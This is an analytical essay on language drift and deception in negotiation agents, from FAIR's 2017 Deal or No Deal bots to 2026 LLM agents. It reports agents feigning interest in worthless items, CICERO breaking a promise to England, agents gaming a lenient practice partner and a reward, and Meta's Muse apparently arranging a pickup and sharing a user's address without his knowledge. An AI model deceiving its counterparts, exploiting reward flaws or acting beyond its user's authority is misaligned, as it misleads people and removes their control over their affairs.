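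The finished agent has one component that chooses what to say, the chooser, and another that puts it into words, the writer. The chooser takes the agent's values, the pool and the conversation as input and picks a code. The writer turns the code and the conversation into a sentence without access to the agent's values, so the agent's goals can influence the wording only through the code. During reinforcement learning, Yarats and Lewis updated only the chooser.

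They then plotted the highest reward each training method could reach at a given limit on perplexity. When reinforcement learning changed all the parameters, high rewards came with poor English. When it changed only the chooser, rewards rose substantially and the language stayed close to human usage. The agent also repeated itself less, sending the same message twice in 1% of its dialogues, compared with 12% for the 2017 training method.

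The codes helped even without reward training. An agent with codes, trained only by imitation, averaged 6.75 points over 1,000 games against the older word-by-word design, which averaged 5.33 against itself. In another 1,000 dialogues, the agent with codes sent simple messages such as "deal" or "ok" 245 times, compared with 815 for its partner, a model without codes. This is probably because different wordings of one counter-offer now share a code, so "deal" competes with all of them together instead of with each one separately. However, the agent contradicted itself within a message more often, 23 times compared with 11.

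Planning improved too. Against an agent that didn't plan, running rollouts on candidates with different codes raised the average from 7.81 to 8.41.

Yarats and Lewis also compared six agents with human players in 1,415 dialogues, and the participants then rated their partner's language from 1 to 5.

| Partner | Partner's average score | Language rating |
|---|---|---|
| New design with rollouts | 7.45 | 3.55 |
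| Older design with rollouts | 6.99 | 3.43 |
| New design with reinforcement learning | 6.26 | 3.60 |
| Older design with reinforcement learning | 6.01 | 3.52 |
| New design, imitation only | 5.42 | 3.68 |
| Older design, imitation only | 5.30 | 3.56 |
| Another person | 6.64 | 3.85 |

The new design beat the older one in all three pairs, but not by much. With about 200 dialogues per type of partner, chance could account for much of even the largest gap, 0.46 points. Yarats and Lewis gave no agreement rates, so we can't tell whether the extra points came from better deals or from fewer failed negotiations.

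The language ratings also support the repair less strongly than the perplexity plot does. Reinforcement learning lowered the older design's rating by 0.04 and the new design's by 0.08, both tiny amounts. Yarats and Lewis had tuned the older design carefully for this comparison, which apparently kept its English good enough that people barely noticed a difference.

### Rough labels and borrowed sentences

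He and colleagues wrote their categories by hand. Their agent has three components:

1. A parser turns each message into a rough label with simple keyword rules. An offer of $50 becomes propose(price=50), and words such as "great" or "deal" count as agreement.
2. A manager reads the labels so far and picks the next one. It has fewer than ten types of move to choose from, plus the prices or items that go with them.
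3. A generator finds a sentence that a person wrote in a similar situation and fills in the details. From "How about $150?" it keeps "How about [price]?" and inserts whatever price the manager chose.

This resembles NegoChat's use of hand-made labels, but here the labels can leave out most of the meaning. If a buyer asks about the condition of a television, the manager only has to choose "inform", and the generator uses the buyer's question to find a suitable answer.

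Reinforcement learning changes only the manager. Because the generator reuses human sentences, each sentence stays readable whatever the manager learns.

He and colleagues compared this design with word-level agents on their Craigslist task and on FAIR's game. For FAIR's game, they ran the word-level agents on FAIR's published code and had them practise against a fixed partner. They left out the 2017 method's rollouts and its imitation updates during reinforcement learning. They also trained agents for different goals, rewarding some for their own points and others for an equal outcome. People then chatted with an agent or another person and rated from 1 to 5 whether their partner had shown "reasonable human behavior".

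| Partner in FAIR's game | Human-likeness | Partner's points to the person's | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.6 | 5.5 to 5.3 | 78% |
| Word-level, imitation only | 3.8 | 4.7 to 5.0 | 70% |
| Word-level, trained for points | 1.7 | 2.9 to 1.8 | 33% |
| Word-level, trained for equal outcomes | 3.2 | 5.7 to 5.9 | 79% |
| Label-based, imitation only | 3.2 | 5.2 to 5.0 | 67% |
| Label-based, trained for points | 2.8 | 3.3 to 2.3 | 38% |
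| Label-based, with hand-written rules | 4.2 | 5.2 to 5.2 | 72% |

Training for points lowered the word-level agent's rating by 2.1 and the label-based agent's by only 0.4. This is good evidence for separating what to say from how to say it, although the label-based agent started from a lower rating.

Lewis and colleagues never tested their two safeguards, a fixed partner and imitation updates, separately. The result for the word-level agent gives some evidence about the first, since a fixed partner without imitation updates did not keep its conversations natural. But its 33% agreement rate isn't a fair measure of FAIR's RL agent, which also had the imitation updates and reached agreement with people 67.3% of the time.

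### Repeated English instead of shorthand

A typical word-level agent picked an offer and then kept repeating a sentence such as "i need the ball", so these agents did not sound like Bob and Alice. On the Craigslist task, three sentences made up 82% to 100% of what each reward-trained word-level agent wrote.

This drift differs from that in the Bob and Alice transcript, where the grammar broke down. He and colleagues' agents mostly kept their grammar but lost variety, so people could understand them but found them unnatural. Training with a fixed partner probably explains much of the difference, because ordinary English still worked best on that partner, but nothing in the reward favoured varied sentences.

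Imitation updates don't reliably prevent this either. Zhao and colleagues trained a word-level agent on FAIR's game, using FAIR's ratio of four reinforcement updates to one imitation update. They compared it with an agent that chose the content of each message as a combination of ten learned symbols, each with 20 possible values. They used no imitation updates for this second agent, and reinforcement learning left the part that writes the words unchanged.

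| Agent | Perplexity | Average reward | Different messages used in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, before reward training | 5.23 | 3.75 | 109 |
| Word-level, after | 8.23 | 7.61 | 5 |
| Learned symbols, before | 5.35 | 2.65 | 58 |
| Learned symbols, after | 6.14 | 7.27 | 202 |

The word-level agent used five different messages across 200 test scenarios. It had learned that the simulated partner eventually gave in if it insisted on the hat and the ball several times. The agent with learned symbols scored almost as high and used more varied messages than before training. In the sample conversations that Zhao and colleagues examined, it asked about preferences and tried different offers.

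The word-level agent's perplexity rose by 57%, compared with 7% for FAIR's RL agent, so imitating people after every fourth update doesn't guarantee that an agent's language will stay close to theirs. The two figures don't show which training recipe limits drift better, because Zhao and colleagues used a different network and kept the version that performed best in simulation.

The perplexity of the agent with learned symbols rose by 15%, even though reward training never changed the part that writes its words. Most of that rise must come from the agent choosing to say different things, not from worse English. Lewis and colleagues had warned that some of their own 7% rise might reflect strategy, and this result suggests that all of it could have.

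Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a second task, answering requests about trains and other bookings. A program checked whether the agent had supplied the right information. The word-level agent learned to pass this check by stringing together train numbers, days and places, and its perplexity rose from 3.98 to 17.11. Adding one imitation update for every 100 reinforcement updates restored much of its English but limited its reward. The agent with learned symbols reached a similar success rate, about 79%, with a perplexity of 5.22.

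### Better language, the same stubbornness

Cleaner language did not fix the agents' bargaining. When the label-based agent built by He and colleagues was trained to maximize its points, it learned to make an offer and refuse to change it. It reached agreement with people only 38% of the time, slightly more than the word-level agent's 33%. Assuming failed talks were scored as 0, both agents averaged nearly 9 points in the deals they did reach.

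He and colleagues blamed the practice partner, which gave in to insistence more easily than people do. The same flaw had affected FAIR's agents, and choosing labels instead of words did not remove it.

The stubbornness may also have lowered the human-likeness ratings. He and colleagues asked about reasonable behaviour rather than the quality of the English, and a partner who never compromises can seem unreasonable even when its sentences are well formed. The label-based agent's rating of 2.8 may therefore understate how natural its language was.

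Changing the agent's goal improved its bargaining more than changing its design did. The word-level agent trained for equal outcomes earned 5.7 points when negotiating with people, almost twice as many as the one trained to maximise its own points. It made reasonable offers that people accepted quickly, and its conversations stayed natural even though reinforcement learning could change all its words.

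Hand-written rules also worked. One label-based agent kept an estimate of what each item was worth to its partner. When the two disagreed, it subtracted each item's estimated value to the partner from its value to itself, gave up the item with the lowest result, and took an item that seemed worthless to the partner. For example, it would give up a book worth 2 to itself and apparently 5 to its partner (a difference of −3) rather than a hat worth 5 to itself and apparently 1 to its partner (a difference of 4). The agent reached agreement in 72% of its dialogues and came closest to people in human-likeness.

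Even with the codes that Yarats and Lewis introduced, their planning agents said "deal" while changing the terms, because separating content from wording doesn't stop an agent from choosing misleading content.

Labels make an agent's choices easier to inspect. He et al. (2018) published their evaluation dialogues, so someone could run the parser over them and count how often an agent requests items worth nothing to it. The parser would probably miss requests phrased as "everything else", though.

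### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

Large language models generally use one network for content and wording, as FAIR's first agents did. Developers who train them on human preferences usually limit drift with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the objective as:

reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

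KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The coefficient β sets how much a given amount of movement costs. In practice, the program estimates the penalty word by word:

penalty for a word = β × (log p under the trained model − log p under the starting model)

Suppose the trained model assigns another "to me" a probability of 0.5, while the starting model assigns it 0.02. The difference in logarithms is about 3.2. With β at 0.04, the penalty for twenty such repetitions is about 2.6, more than the reward of 1 for a successful answer. With β at 0.001, the penalty is only 0.06. An ordinary word to which both models assign the same probability adds no penalty.

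The starting model in this formula is a frozen copy that only supplies probabilities for comparison, whereas FAIR's frozen partner replied in the negotiations. The penalty is closer to FAIR's imitation updates, except that it keeps the model close to its own earlier probabilities instead of training it on human examples.

Without the penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit errors in the reward, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). The agent with five messages was a small example of this. Researchers also use the penalty in specialised models. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026) includes one to prevent "language degradation" during reinforcement learning of a language model for studying catalysts.

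### Drift in models that reason

The penalty has become less standard in training models to solve math and programming problems. These models write out a chain of thought before answering, and training typically rewards a correct final answer. The chain of thought can change freely, much as the negotiators' messages could when only the final split earned points.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used training method, drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. The results in *APO* (2025) only partly support this choice. A model trained without the penalty did better on a test of mathematical reasoning with images for most of the training, but later declined while the penalised model kept improving. The penalised model did better on general tests throughout.

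The Chinese company DeepSeek kept a penalty but made it weak. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the coefficient for the R1-Zero model was 0.001, and the researchers replaced the comparison model with the latest version every 400 training steps, so the point of comparison moved as the model changed. R1-Zero became very good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

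DeepSeek first trained its next model, R1, on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but performance slightly worse. Such a reward catches language mixing, but it would have given Bob and Alice a score of 100% despite their drift, because every word they used was English.

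DeepSeek also separated thinking from presentation when it trained R1 to be helpful, scoring only the final summary to avoid interfering with the reasoning. This resembles the 2018 repairs, although a single network writes both the reasoning and the summary.

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) define drift as the average KL divergence between human language and the model's output. They prove that training a model to imitate worked examples keeps drift below a fixed limit, while rewarding only correct answers sets no limit. Worked examples include the reasoning, so a model gets worse at imitating them as it makes human-like reasoning less likely, but a reward for the answer does not depend on the reasoning.

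Having no limit doesn't mean that drift will happen, so Sullivan and Koller also trained three small models on school mathematics problems. They cut each model's reasoning off at ten points and had other models guess its answer from each fragment, without seeing the question. For two of the models, reasoning learned through reward was harder to follow than reasoning learned from examples. The third, which could already solve most of the problems, showed almost no difference. They concluded that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour. For the two models that drifted, separate training runs were also worse at following each other's reasoning, which suggests that each run had developed its own habits.

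Their most worrying theorem is that any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can reach. It supports only limited conclusions about drift from English, because their measure covers the answer as well as the reasoning. A model that assigns higher probability to correct answers counts as drifting even if its explanations stay in plain English. The theorem also doesn't show how much reward a given cap would take away, and they haven't tested it in an experiment. The small loss DeepSeek reported for its language reward is more useful for judging how much limiting drift hurts a model in practice.

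Drift now also appears in text that people read. The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* describes "Claudish", a nickname for the compressed English of coding agents, which often use terms such as "load-bearing" and pack complicated relationships into very short statements. This is nearly the opposite of the drift in Alice's messages, which were padded with repetition.

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, tested one possible cause by training a small model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences, with a penalty for length. Without a KL penalty, the model dropped the optional word "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it was trained on, whereas people include or omit it depending on the context. A KL coefficient of 0.04 slowed the shift but did not stop it. The experiment shows that pressure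 for brevity can change grammar, but not that this happened in commercial models.

The trend has exceptions. Clark and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with its predecessor, Opus 5, on features that make English hard to read. Opus 5.5 used these features less in 19 of 21 comparisons.

Imitation can spread drift if the examples come from a model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins in its models' metaphors to a reward that scored such metaphors too highly when training a "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. The habit spread to responses without the personality, and OpenAI found many creature words in the examples it used for later imitation training. FAIR's imitation updates used only human dialogues, so they could not reinforce an agent's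 own habits in this way.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to limit mentions of goblins.

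## The same game replayed, 2023 to 2026

Separating content from wording improved the agents' English but not their bargaining, because they still practised against a partner that gave in too easily. Chawla and colleagues used FAIR's code and data to train six agents that differed in their reward and practice partner, then had each one negotiate with nearly 100 people. Later teams replaced the small network with large language models, and by 2026 Meta, Facebook's parent company, was offering the public an agent that could haggle for them.

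### Six agents from FAIR's code

The partner's willingness to agree came from the human dialogues, about 80% of which end in a deal. To see how stubborn this had made the standard reward-trained agent, Chawla and colleagues had two copies of it negotiate over one book, two hats and two balls. Both valued the book at 2. One valued each hat at 3 and each ball at 1, and the other valued each hat at 1 and each ball at 3.

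An easy deal would have given one agent the hats and the other the balls, with the book going to either, for scores of 8 and 6. In the printed conversation, the agents kept restating what they needed until they hit the limit of 20 messages, and both scored 0.

The researchers tried two remedies. One was a "fair" reward, adapted from a 1999 formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. The agent gets its own points minus three quarters of the gap between the two players' scores. Under this rule, an 8–0 deal is worth 2 to the agent and an 8–7 deal is worth 7.25, whereas FAIR's "selfish" reward gives 8 for both.

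The other remedy was a tougher practice partner. Chawla and colleagues first trained one selfish and one fair agent against the frozen imitation model, as FAIR had done. They then froze those two agents and used them as partners for four more. Each agent played nearly 16,000 practice games. A game that reached 20 messages earned no points, so an agent with a stubborn partner could learn what it loses by failing to reach a deal.

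| Reward | Practice partner | Agent's points with people | Person's points | Walkaways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model (FAIR's method) | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

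The agents' own scores did not differ significantly. The selfish agent trained with a selfish practice partner beat the standard one by 0.32 points. Its human partners scored 1.48 points more on average than the standard agent's partners, a significant difference. So the tougher training taught the agent to leave more for the other side without measurably lowering its own score. Chawla and colleagues compare this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, in which self-interest ends up serving others.

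People scored higher partly because fewer talks failed. Walkaways ended 19 of the standard selfish agent's 96 negotiations, and 10 of 103 for the one with a selfish practice partner. The practice partner had a statistically significant effect on walkaways among the three selfish agents, but the counts are small, so I wouldn't rely on the exact size of the gap. People also scored higher in the deals they reached, averaging 6.85 points instead of 5.86.

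Even the standard agent reached deals more often than FAIR's RL agent, which failed to agree with people in about a third of its games. Some of that difference probably arose because Chawla and colleagues corrected mismatched final entries by hand when the players had plainly agreed.

### A fair reward can favour waste

People liked the fair agents better and were more satisfied with the outcome. But one of the printed conversations shows an odd property of the fair reward. The pool held two books, three hats and a ball. The agent valued the ball at 7, each hat at 1 and the books at 0. It asked for the ball and the books, and the person took the hats, so the agent scored 7 points and the person scored 6.

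The books were worth 4 points to the person and nothing to the agent. Handing them over would have changed the result from 7–6 to 7–10, but it would have lowered the agent's fair reward from 6.25 to 4.75. The formula penalises a gap in either direction, so the agent gets a higher reward by keeping the books.

This may be why the fair agents' deals were less efficient. The two sides together averaged 12.0 to 12.7 points per agreed deal with the fair agents and 12.8 to 13.4 with the selfish ones. The fair agents' advantage in total points came from reaching more deals.

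### Worthless items in the printed conversations

Chawla and colleagues printed seven conversations between their agents and people, but did not count how often the agents feigned interest. In five of the seven, one type of item was worth nothing to the agent, and in three of those five the agent asked for it anyway. In one of those three, the fair agent kept the books, which were worth nothing to it.

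Another involved the standard selfish agent, which valued two books at 3 each, two hats at 2 each and three balls at 0. It opened by asking for the hats and books. When the person wanted both books, the agent demanded the balls and books instead. That left only the hats, which were worth nothing to the person, who walked away. The switch makes no sense as a tactic, since the new demand was worth less to the agent than its opening one and was worse for the person.

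The third looks much more like feigned interest. The agent, which had trained against a selfish partner, was dividing one book, four hats and two balls with a person. It valued each hat at 2, each ball at 1 and the book at 0. The person valued the book at 4, each ball at 3 and the hats at 0. After the person offered it all the hats, the agent wrote, "i need the hats and the book". It later gave up its demand for the book and got the hats and a ball, scoring 9 points to the person's 7. The original offer would have given the agent 8 and the person 10.

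Here the agent named the worthless item and claimed to need it, which FAIR's agent never did in its famous example. It's unclear whether the claim helped. The person responded by repeating the same offer, and added a ball only after the agent wrote "i can't do that". The agent then refused the new offer and, in the same message, asked for exactly what it contained, so it was not bluffing carefully. Seven selected conversations can't show how often agents of this kind request worthless items, but they do make such requests look fairly ordinary.

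### Training without a frozen partner

All six agents trained with a frozen partner. Chawla and colleagues also tried to train an agent that could adapt to many kinds of partner, but training became unstable when the partner was not fixed. They connected this with FAIR's experience in 2017 but did not describe any drift in the language. They suggested as an explanation that conversations in this game are too short for an agent to work out what kind of partner it has.

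### A language model trained on its better games

Liao and colleagues let both sides change. They used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that had already learned from a vast amount of text, and gave it the rules of the game but no example dialogues. Their training method, called filtered behaviour cloning, repeats a simple cycle:

1. Two copies of the model play 500 games.
2. The program computes the average score and keeps each player's side of a dialogue only if that player scored above it.
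3. The model trains to imitate the dialogues that remain, and the updated model plays the next 500 games.

They ran up to ten rounds. This method discards bad games, whereas REINFORCE lowers the probability of the words used in them.

They also varied the reward. In the mixed version, each player scored their own points, as in FAIR's rules. In the cooperative version, each player received the two players' combined points. In the competitive version, each received their own points minus the other's.

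| Version and partner | Score before training | Best score after | Games ending in a deal, before and after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, copy of itself | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8% to 96.4% |
| Mixed, people | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3% to 76.5% |
| Cooperative, copy of itself | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8% to 91.0% |
| Cooperative, people | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7% to 64.0% |

Liao and colleagues report these gains as 14 to 17 times in self-play and 2.5 to 6 times with people. The multiples are correct, but the larger ones mean little because they start from scores below 1. GPT-3.5 started higher, at 4.6, only in the cooperative game with people, who could steer it past its mistakes. Before training, it invented items, lost track of its own item values and rarely entered a split that matched its partner's. OpenAI's stronger GPT-4 averaged 4.3 in the mixed game without any training on the game. Training GPT-3.5 on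 just 300 of FAIR's human dialogues raised its score from 0.4 to 5.3 before any self-play.

The model mostly learned to reach deals rather than to bargain for better ones. Dividing the mixed-game scores by the share of games that ended in a deal gives roughly 6 points per deal both before and after training, in self-play and with people. Liao and colleagues checked this more carefully by correlating scores with rounds of training. With people, the correlation disappeared once they left out the failed games. In self-play some improvement remained, but it didn't carry over to human partners.

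About two thirds of the model's completed deals with people were Pareto optimal both before and after training, compared with 76.9% for human pairs in 2017. Its final average with people was 4.9 points, close to the 4.7 of FAIR's far smaller imitation model.

### English survived, but one convention flipped

After ten rounds, people could still negotiate with the model in English. Given FAIR's experience, the language should have drifted, because both players were changing together and the training included no human dialogues to keep their usage normal.

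Mixed-game conversations became shorter and less varied, while cooperative ones, in which the models often told each other their exact values, grew longer. The reward probably explains the difference, since a player who shares the other's points benefits from being open. Liao and colleagues also suspected that the filter removed long arguments in the mixed game because they tended to end without a deal.

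They suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the copies to overfit to each other, or that a model trained on text from many people drifts less easily. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The competitive version did produce something like a private code. The model learned to enter its partner's share instead of its own. Suppose two copies agree that A takes three of the five balls and B takes two. A enters 2 and B enters 3. The numbers still add up to five, so the program accepts the deal, but each player gets the other's share. If a person plays B and enters 2 as agreed, the total is four and both players score nothing.

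In preliminary tests with people, this model failed to reach a deal in about 95% of games. It used only ordinary English words, so a perplexity test on its messages might have missed the problem. Liao and colleagues attribute the problem to the shortage of successful games, because when very few dialogues pass the filter, a strange habit in those few can come to dominate the model's behavior.

### Both sides learning in 2026

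In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used much stronger models to revisit the choice between a frozen and a learning partner. They started from two sizes of Qwen 3.5, an open language model, and trained some agents against a frozen partner and others in pairs where both agents learned.

Each agent in a learning pair had its own parameters and reward. To keep training stable, the researchers had one agent face an older version of its partner in about 30% of rounds, and updated the two agents at different speeds. They also penalised each agent for moving away from its starting point. They tested the trained agents on 1,000 of FAIR's scenarios. The results below are for the larger size.

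| Agent | Agreement with GLM-5.2 | Agreement with DeepSeek V4 Pro | Agreement with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against frozen Qwen | 79.4% | 59.6% | 56.3% |
| Trained against DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.4% | 86.4% | 46.2% |
| Learning pair, first agent | 94.8% | 98.4% | 71.9% |
| Learning pair, second agent | 92.9% | 92.7% | 70.6% |

The agent in the top row had the same problem as FAIR's, nine years later. It reached a deal in 89.7% of games with the partner it had trained against, and earned about 76% of its maximum points per deal. With DeepSeek's model, it reached a deal in only 59.6% of games and earned 32% of its maximum points per deal.

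The agents from the learning pair coped much better with unfamiliar opponents. This is also indirect evidence against severe drift, because neither GLM-5.2 nor DeepSeek V4 Pro could have followed a private code developed by the pair. But Wang and colleagues overstate the case when they write that such agents show no collapse when copies meet. Their agreement rate fell to about 71%, which is still a considerable drop, though smaller than that of the agent trained against DeepSeek.

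Agents that reach deals more often also don't always score higher. Counting failed games as zero, the two agents from the learning pair earned about 57% of their maximum points against DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2, which had instructions but no training in the game, reached a deal less often against the same opponent but earned about 62%.

*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) changes the closing rules of *Deal or No Deal* so that a deal closes only when one agent enters a formal proposal and the other formally accepts it. The instructions state that writing "I agree" in plain text has no effect. This prevents the mismatched entries that spoiled many earlier games. It also leaves little to gain from false agreement, since opening with "Deal" no longer helps to end the talks. The instructions also tell both agents to discuss which items they value most and least, so their candour in this version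 comes partly from following the prompt.

### Language models bargaining with people

Stubbornness is less of a problem for language models in some newer experiments. *PieArena* (2026) had students on a negotiation course bargain with language-model agents. When the student was the seller and the agent was the buyer, 92.1% of 89 sessions ended in a deal. In another exercise, between a recruiter and a job candidate, 92.7% of 55 sessions did. These students had studied negotiation, and the recruiting exercise was their final assignment, so they had more reason to settle than FAIR's workers did.

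A study summarised in *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) found the reverse of the 2017 pattern. In bargaining games with several players, language models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people made bolder offers that were rejected more often. Groups of people and groups of models created about the same total value.

Training for a commercial goal can bring back some unwanted behavior. Wang and colleagues also trained sales agents to persuade simulated customers to accept a follow-up contact, starting from about 50,000 transcripts of real calls by Chinese car salespeople. Training both sides raised the larger model's main success rate from 62.8% to 89.6%, but its score for hallucination (made-up information) also rose, from 2.5 to 8.5.

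Companies have begun to try bargaining agents outside simulations. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran a classified-ads marketplace for one week among employees in its San Francisco office, with Claude models representing both buyers and sellers. It wanted to know whether the agents could work out people's preferences, and whether stronger models would outbargain weaker ones.

People can also choose how much of a negotiation to hand over to an agent. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) gave 243 people in three-player bargaining games access to an adviser that recommends moves, a coach that comments on the player's own ideas and a delegate that acts alone.

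Meta released a delegate of this kind in September 2026. *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises a personal agent that can get users more money for a car and "negotiate on their behalf". It also says that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase.

Later that month Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. According to *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026), in Fortune, Muse made a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup without Robb's knowledge. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account.

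Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs wrote publicly that in similar reports the company had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. That doesn't settle this case, because Robb's screenshots don't show whether Muse exceeded its permissions or used ones it already had, as Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*.

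The haggling itself seems to have gone smoothly. But Muse committed Robb to a meeting as well as a price, whether or not it had been given the authority to do so, and FAIR's game has no equivalent. Robb later told Muse not to agree to any more pickups without asking first.

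## Does feigned interest count as deception?

None of the later experiments settled whether the 2017 agents had deceived anyone. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the agents had learned to deceive, but didn't define deception beyond remarking that it requires guessing at another agent's beliefs. Philosophers and AI researchers define it in several ways. Nobody has shown that feigned interest meets the strictest definition. Whether it meets the looser ones depends largely on things FAIR didn't record, above all what the person negotiating with the agent believed.

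### Definitions with and without intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A trick that fools nobody is therefore only an attempt to deceive. A liar has to make a statement they believe to be false, but it is still a lie if the listener doesn't believe it.

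Deceiving doesn't require a false statement, or any statement at all. One of the encyclopedia's examples is packing a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief. In FAIR's best-known conversation, the RL+rollouts agent offered a person the ball in return for "everything else", which included books it had no use for. The offer included no claim about what the books were worth, so it wasn't a lie on the usual definition, but it could still deceive. The later agent in one of Chawla and colleagues' conversations came closer to lying when it claimed to "need" a worthless book.

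The researchers themselves carried out one clear deception of the traditional kind in FAIR's tests. They told participants that their partners were people, knowing this was false, and noted that few seemed to realise it. The paper documents the false statement and its effect, but has no comparable evidence about the agent's interest in the books.

Some philosophers don't require deception to be intentional. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's 1977 definition covers anyone who causes a false belief, on purpose or not, and even someone who merely keeps another person from learning the truth. An agent that hid its lack of interest in the books could easily meet this definition. But many philosophers find it too broad because it would also cover passing on an honest mistake, which they would call misleading rather than deceiving.

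The traditional definition also fits animals poorly. Fallis and Lewis (a different Lewis from FAIR's) point out in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that it excludes fireflies and butterflies that have simply evolved to mislead predators or prey. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, instead define a deceptive state as one whose function is to cause misinformation. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) applies the same idea to people, whether or not they intend to mislead. Krstić, who also defends the functional approach, adds that the behaviour must succeed in misleading.

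Not every effect of a thing is its function. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping, so the noise is a side effect. In the same way, a request for worthless books could mislead people without having the function of misleading them.

The definitions that AI researchers use mostly follow this approach. In *AI Deception*, their 2023 survey of cases, Park, Goldstein and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. They don't require the system to have beliefs or goals. Another survey with the same main title, *AI Deception*, which Boyuan Chen, Jiaming Ji and colleagues published in 2025, borrows from the study of animal signals. Its definition has three conditions:

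- The receiver's action benefits the sender, or could do so.
- The action is a rational response to what the receiver believes.
- The receiver's belief doesn't match the sender's own.

The 2025 survey presents this as a way to avoid assumptions about intention, but the third condition still refers to what the sender believes. For FAIR's agent, the value function can substitute for a belief, since the network receives it as input and it assigns the books a value of 0.

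*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) keeps intention but defines it through behaviour, building on work by Ward and colleagues. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to act differently were that outcome guaranteed anyway. In the paper's example, one player is either strong or weak and can defend or retreat. The other player sees this move and decides whether to attack. A weak player defends in order to look strong. If the opponent were guaranteed not to attack, the weak player would retreat, as an honest policy requires. It therefore defends with the intention of preventing an attack. Researchers can use this test on a program without finding anything like a wish inside it.

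| Definition | Intention needed? | False belief needed? | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | Yes | Yes | The deceiver knows or believes that it is false |
| Functional, as Krstić states it | No | Yes | Misleading is the function of the behaviour |
| Park and colleagues | No | Yes, as a regular pattern | The pattern serves some outcome other than the truth |
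| 2025 survey, *AI Deception* | No | A belief that differs from the sender's | An actual or possible benefit to the sender |

### What the 2023 survey adds to FAIR's evidence

Park and colleagues include FAIR's agents among the systems that learned to deceive. They write that the agents misrepresented their preferences to gain the upper hand. Their only source for this is the 2017 paper, and they add no transcript, count or experiment of their own, so their account is not independent evidence.

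Park and colleagues looked much more closely at CICERO, a program that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and conquest. Meta had described CICERO as largely honest, but they found deceptions in the game records that Meta's paper had not reported. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England against any invasion there, and once England was convinced, told Germany that they were ready to attack. CICERO made the plan with Germany before it made the promise, so a later change of plan can't explain the broken promise.

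The record of FAIR's agent has nothing like the messages to Germany. The agent asked for the books and then stopped asking. It may have planned from the start to give them up, or it may have changed course after the person refused.

Park and colleagues argue that coincidence can't plausibly explain the false beliefs in all their examples. That seems right, but it doesn't settle any single case. Coincidence is a real possibility with FAIR's agents, since an agent that doesn't care about the books will sometimes ask for them anyway. Park and colleagues' definition also requires a systematic pattern, and FAIR's evidence of one is the phrase "numerous cases" and a single conversation.

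### Would the request mislead a trusting reader?

In its announcement, Facebook explains how players are supposed to learn what each other values: "you say you want the ball, so you must value it highly". If people read requests that way, a player's request for an item it considers worthless gives them a false impression of what the player values.

The printed conversation is simple enough that one can calculate how far the agent's opening offer could have misled the person about what it valued. The pool held four books, two hats and a ball. Together they had to be worth 10 points to the agent. Only 12 combinations of whole-number values satisfy this, and in six of them the books are worth nothing. If the game was equally likely to draw any of the 12, the person should have started by assuming an even chance that the agent had no use for the books. The table shows how the opening offer could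 have changed that estimate.

| What the person concludes | Lists still possible | Lists in which the books have value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 12 | 6 (50%) |
| The agent is offering the ball, so the ball is worth 0 to it | 3 | 2 (67%) |
| It is also asking for the books and hats, so both are worth something to it | 2 | 2 (100%) |

On the true list, each hat is worth 5 points and everything else is worth nothing. That list is still possible in the second row but is ruled out in the third. A person who took the whole offer at face value would have ruled out the true list, so the offer was misleading in that sense. It was also partly honest, because the ball really was worthless to the agent.

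Few people would be that trusting, since human players sometimes asked for things they didn't need. A sensible reader would fall somewhere between the second and third rows.

### Whether the person was misled, and whether it helped

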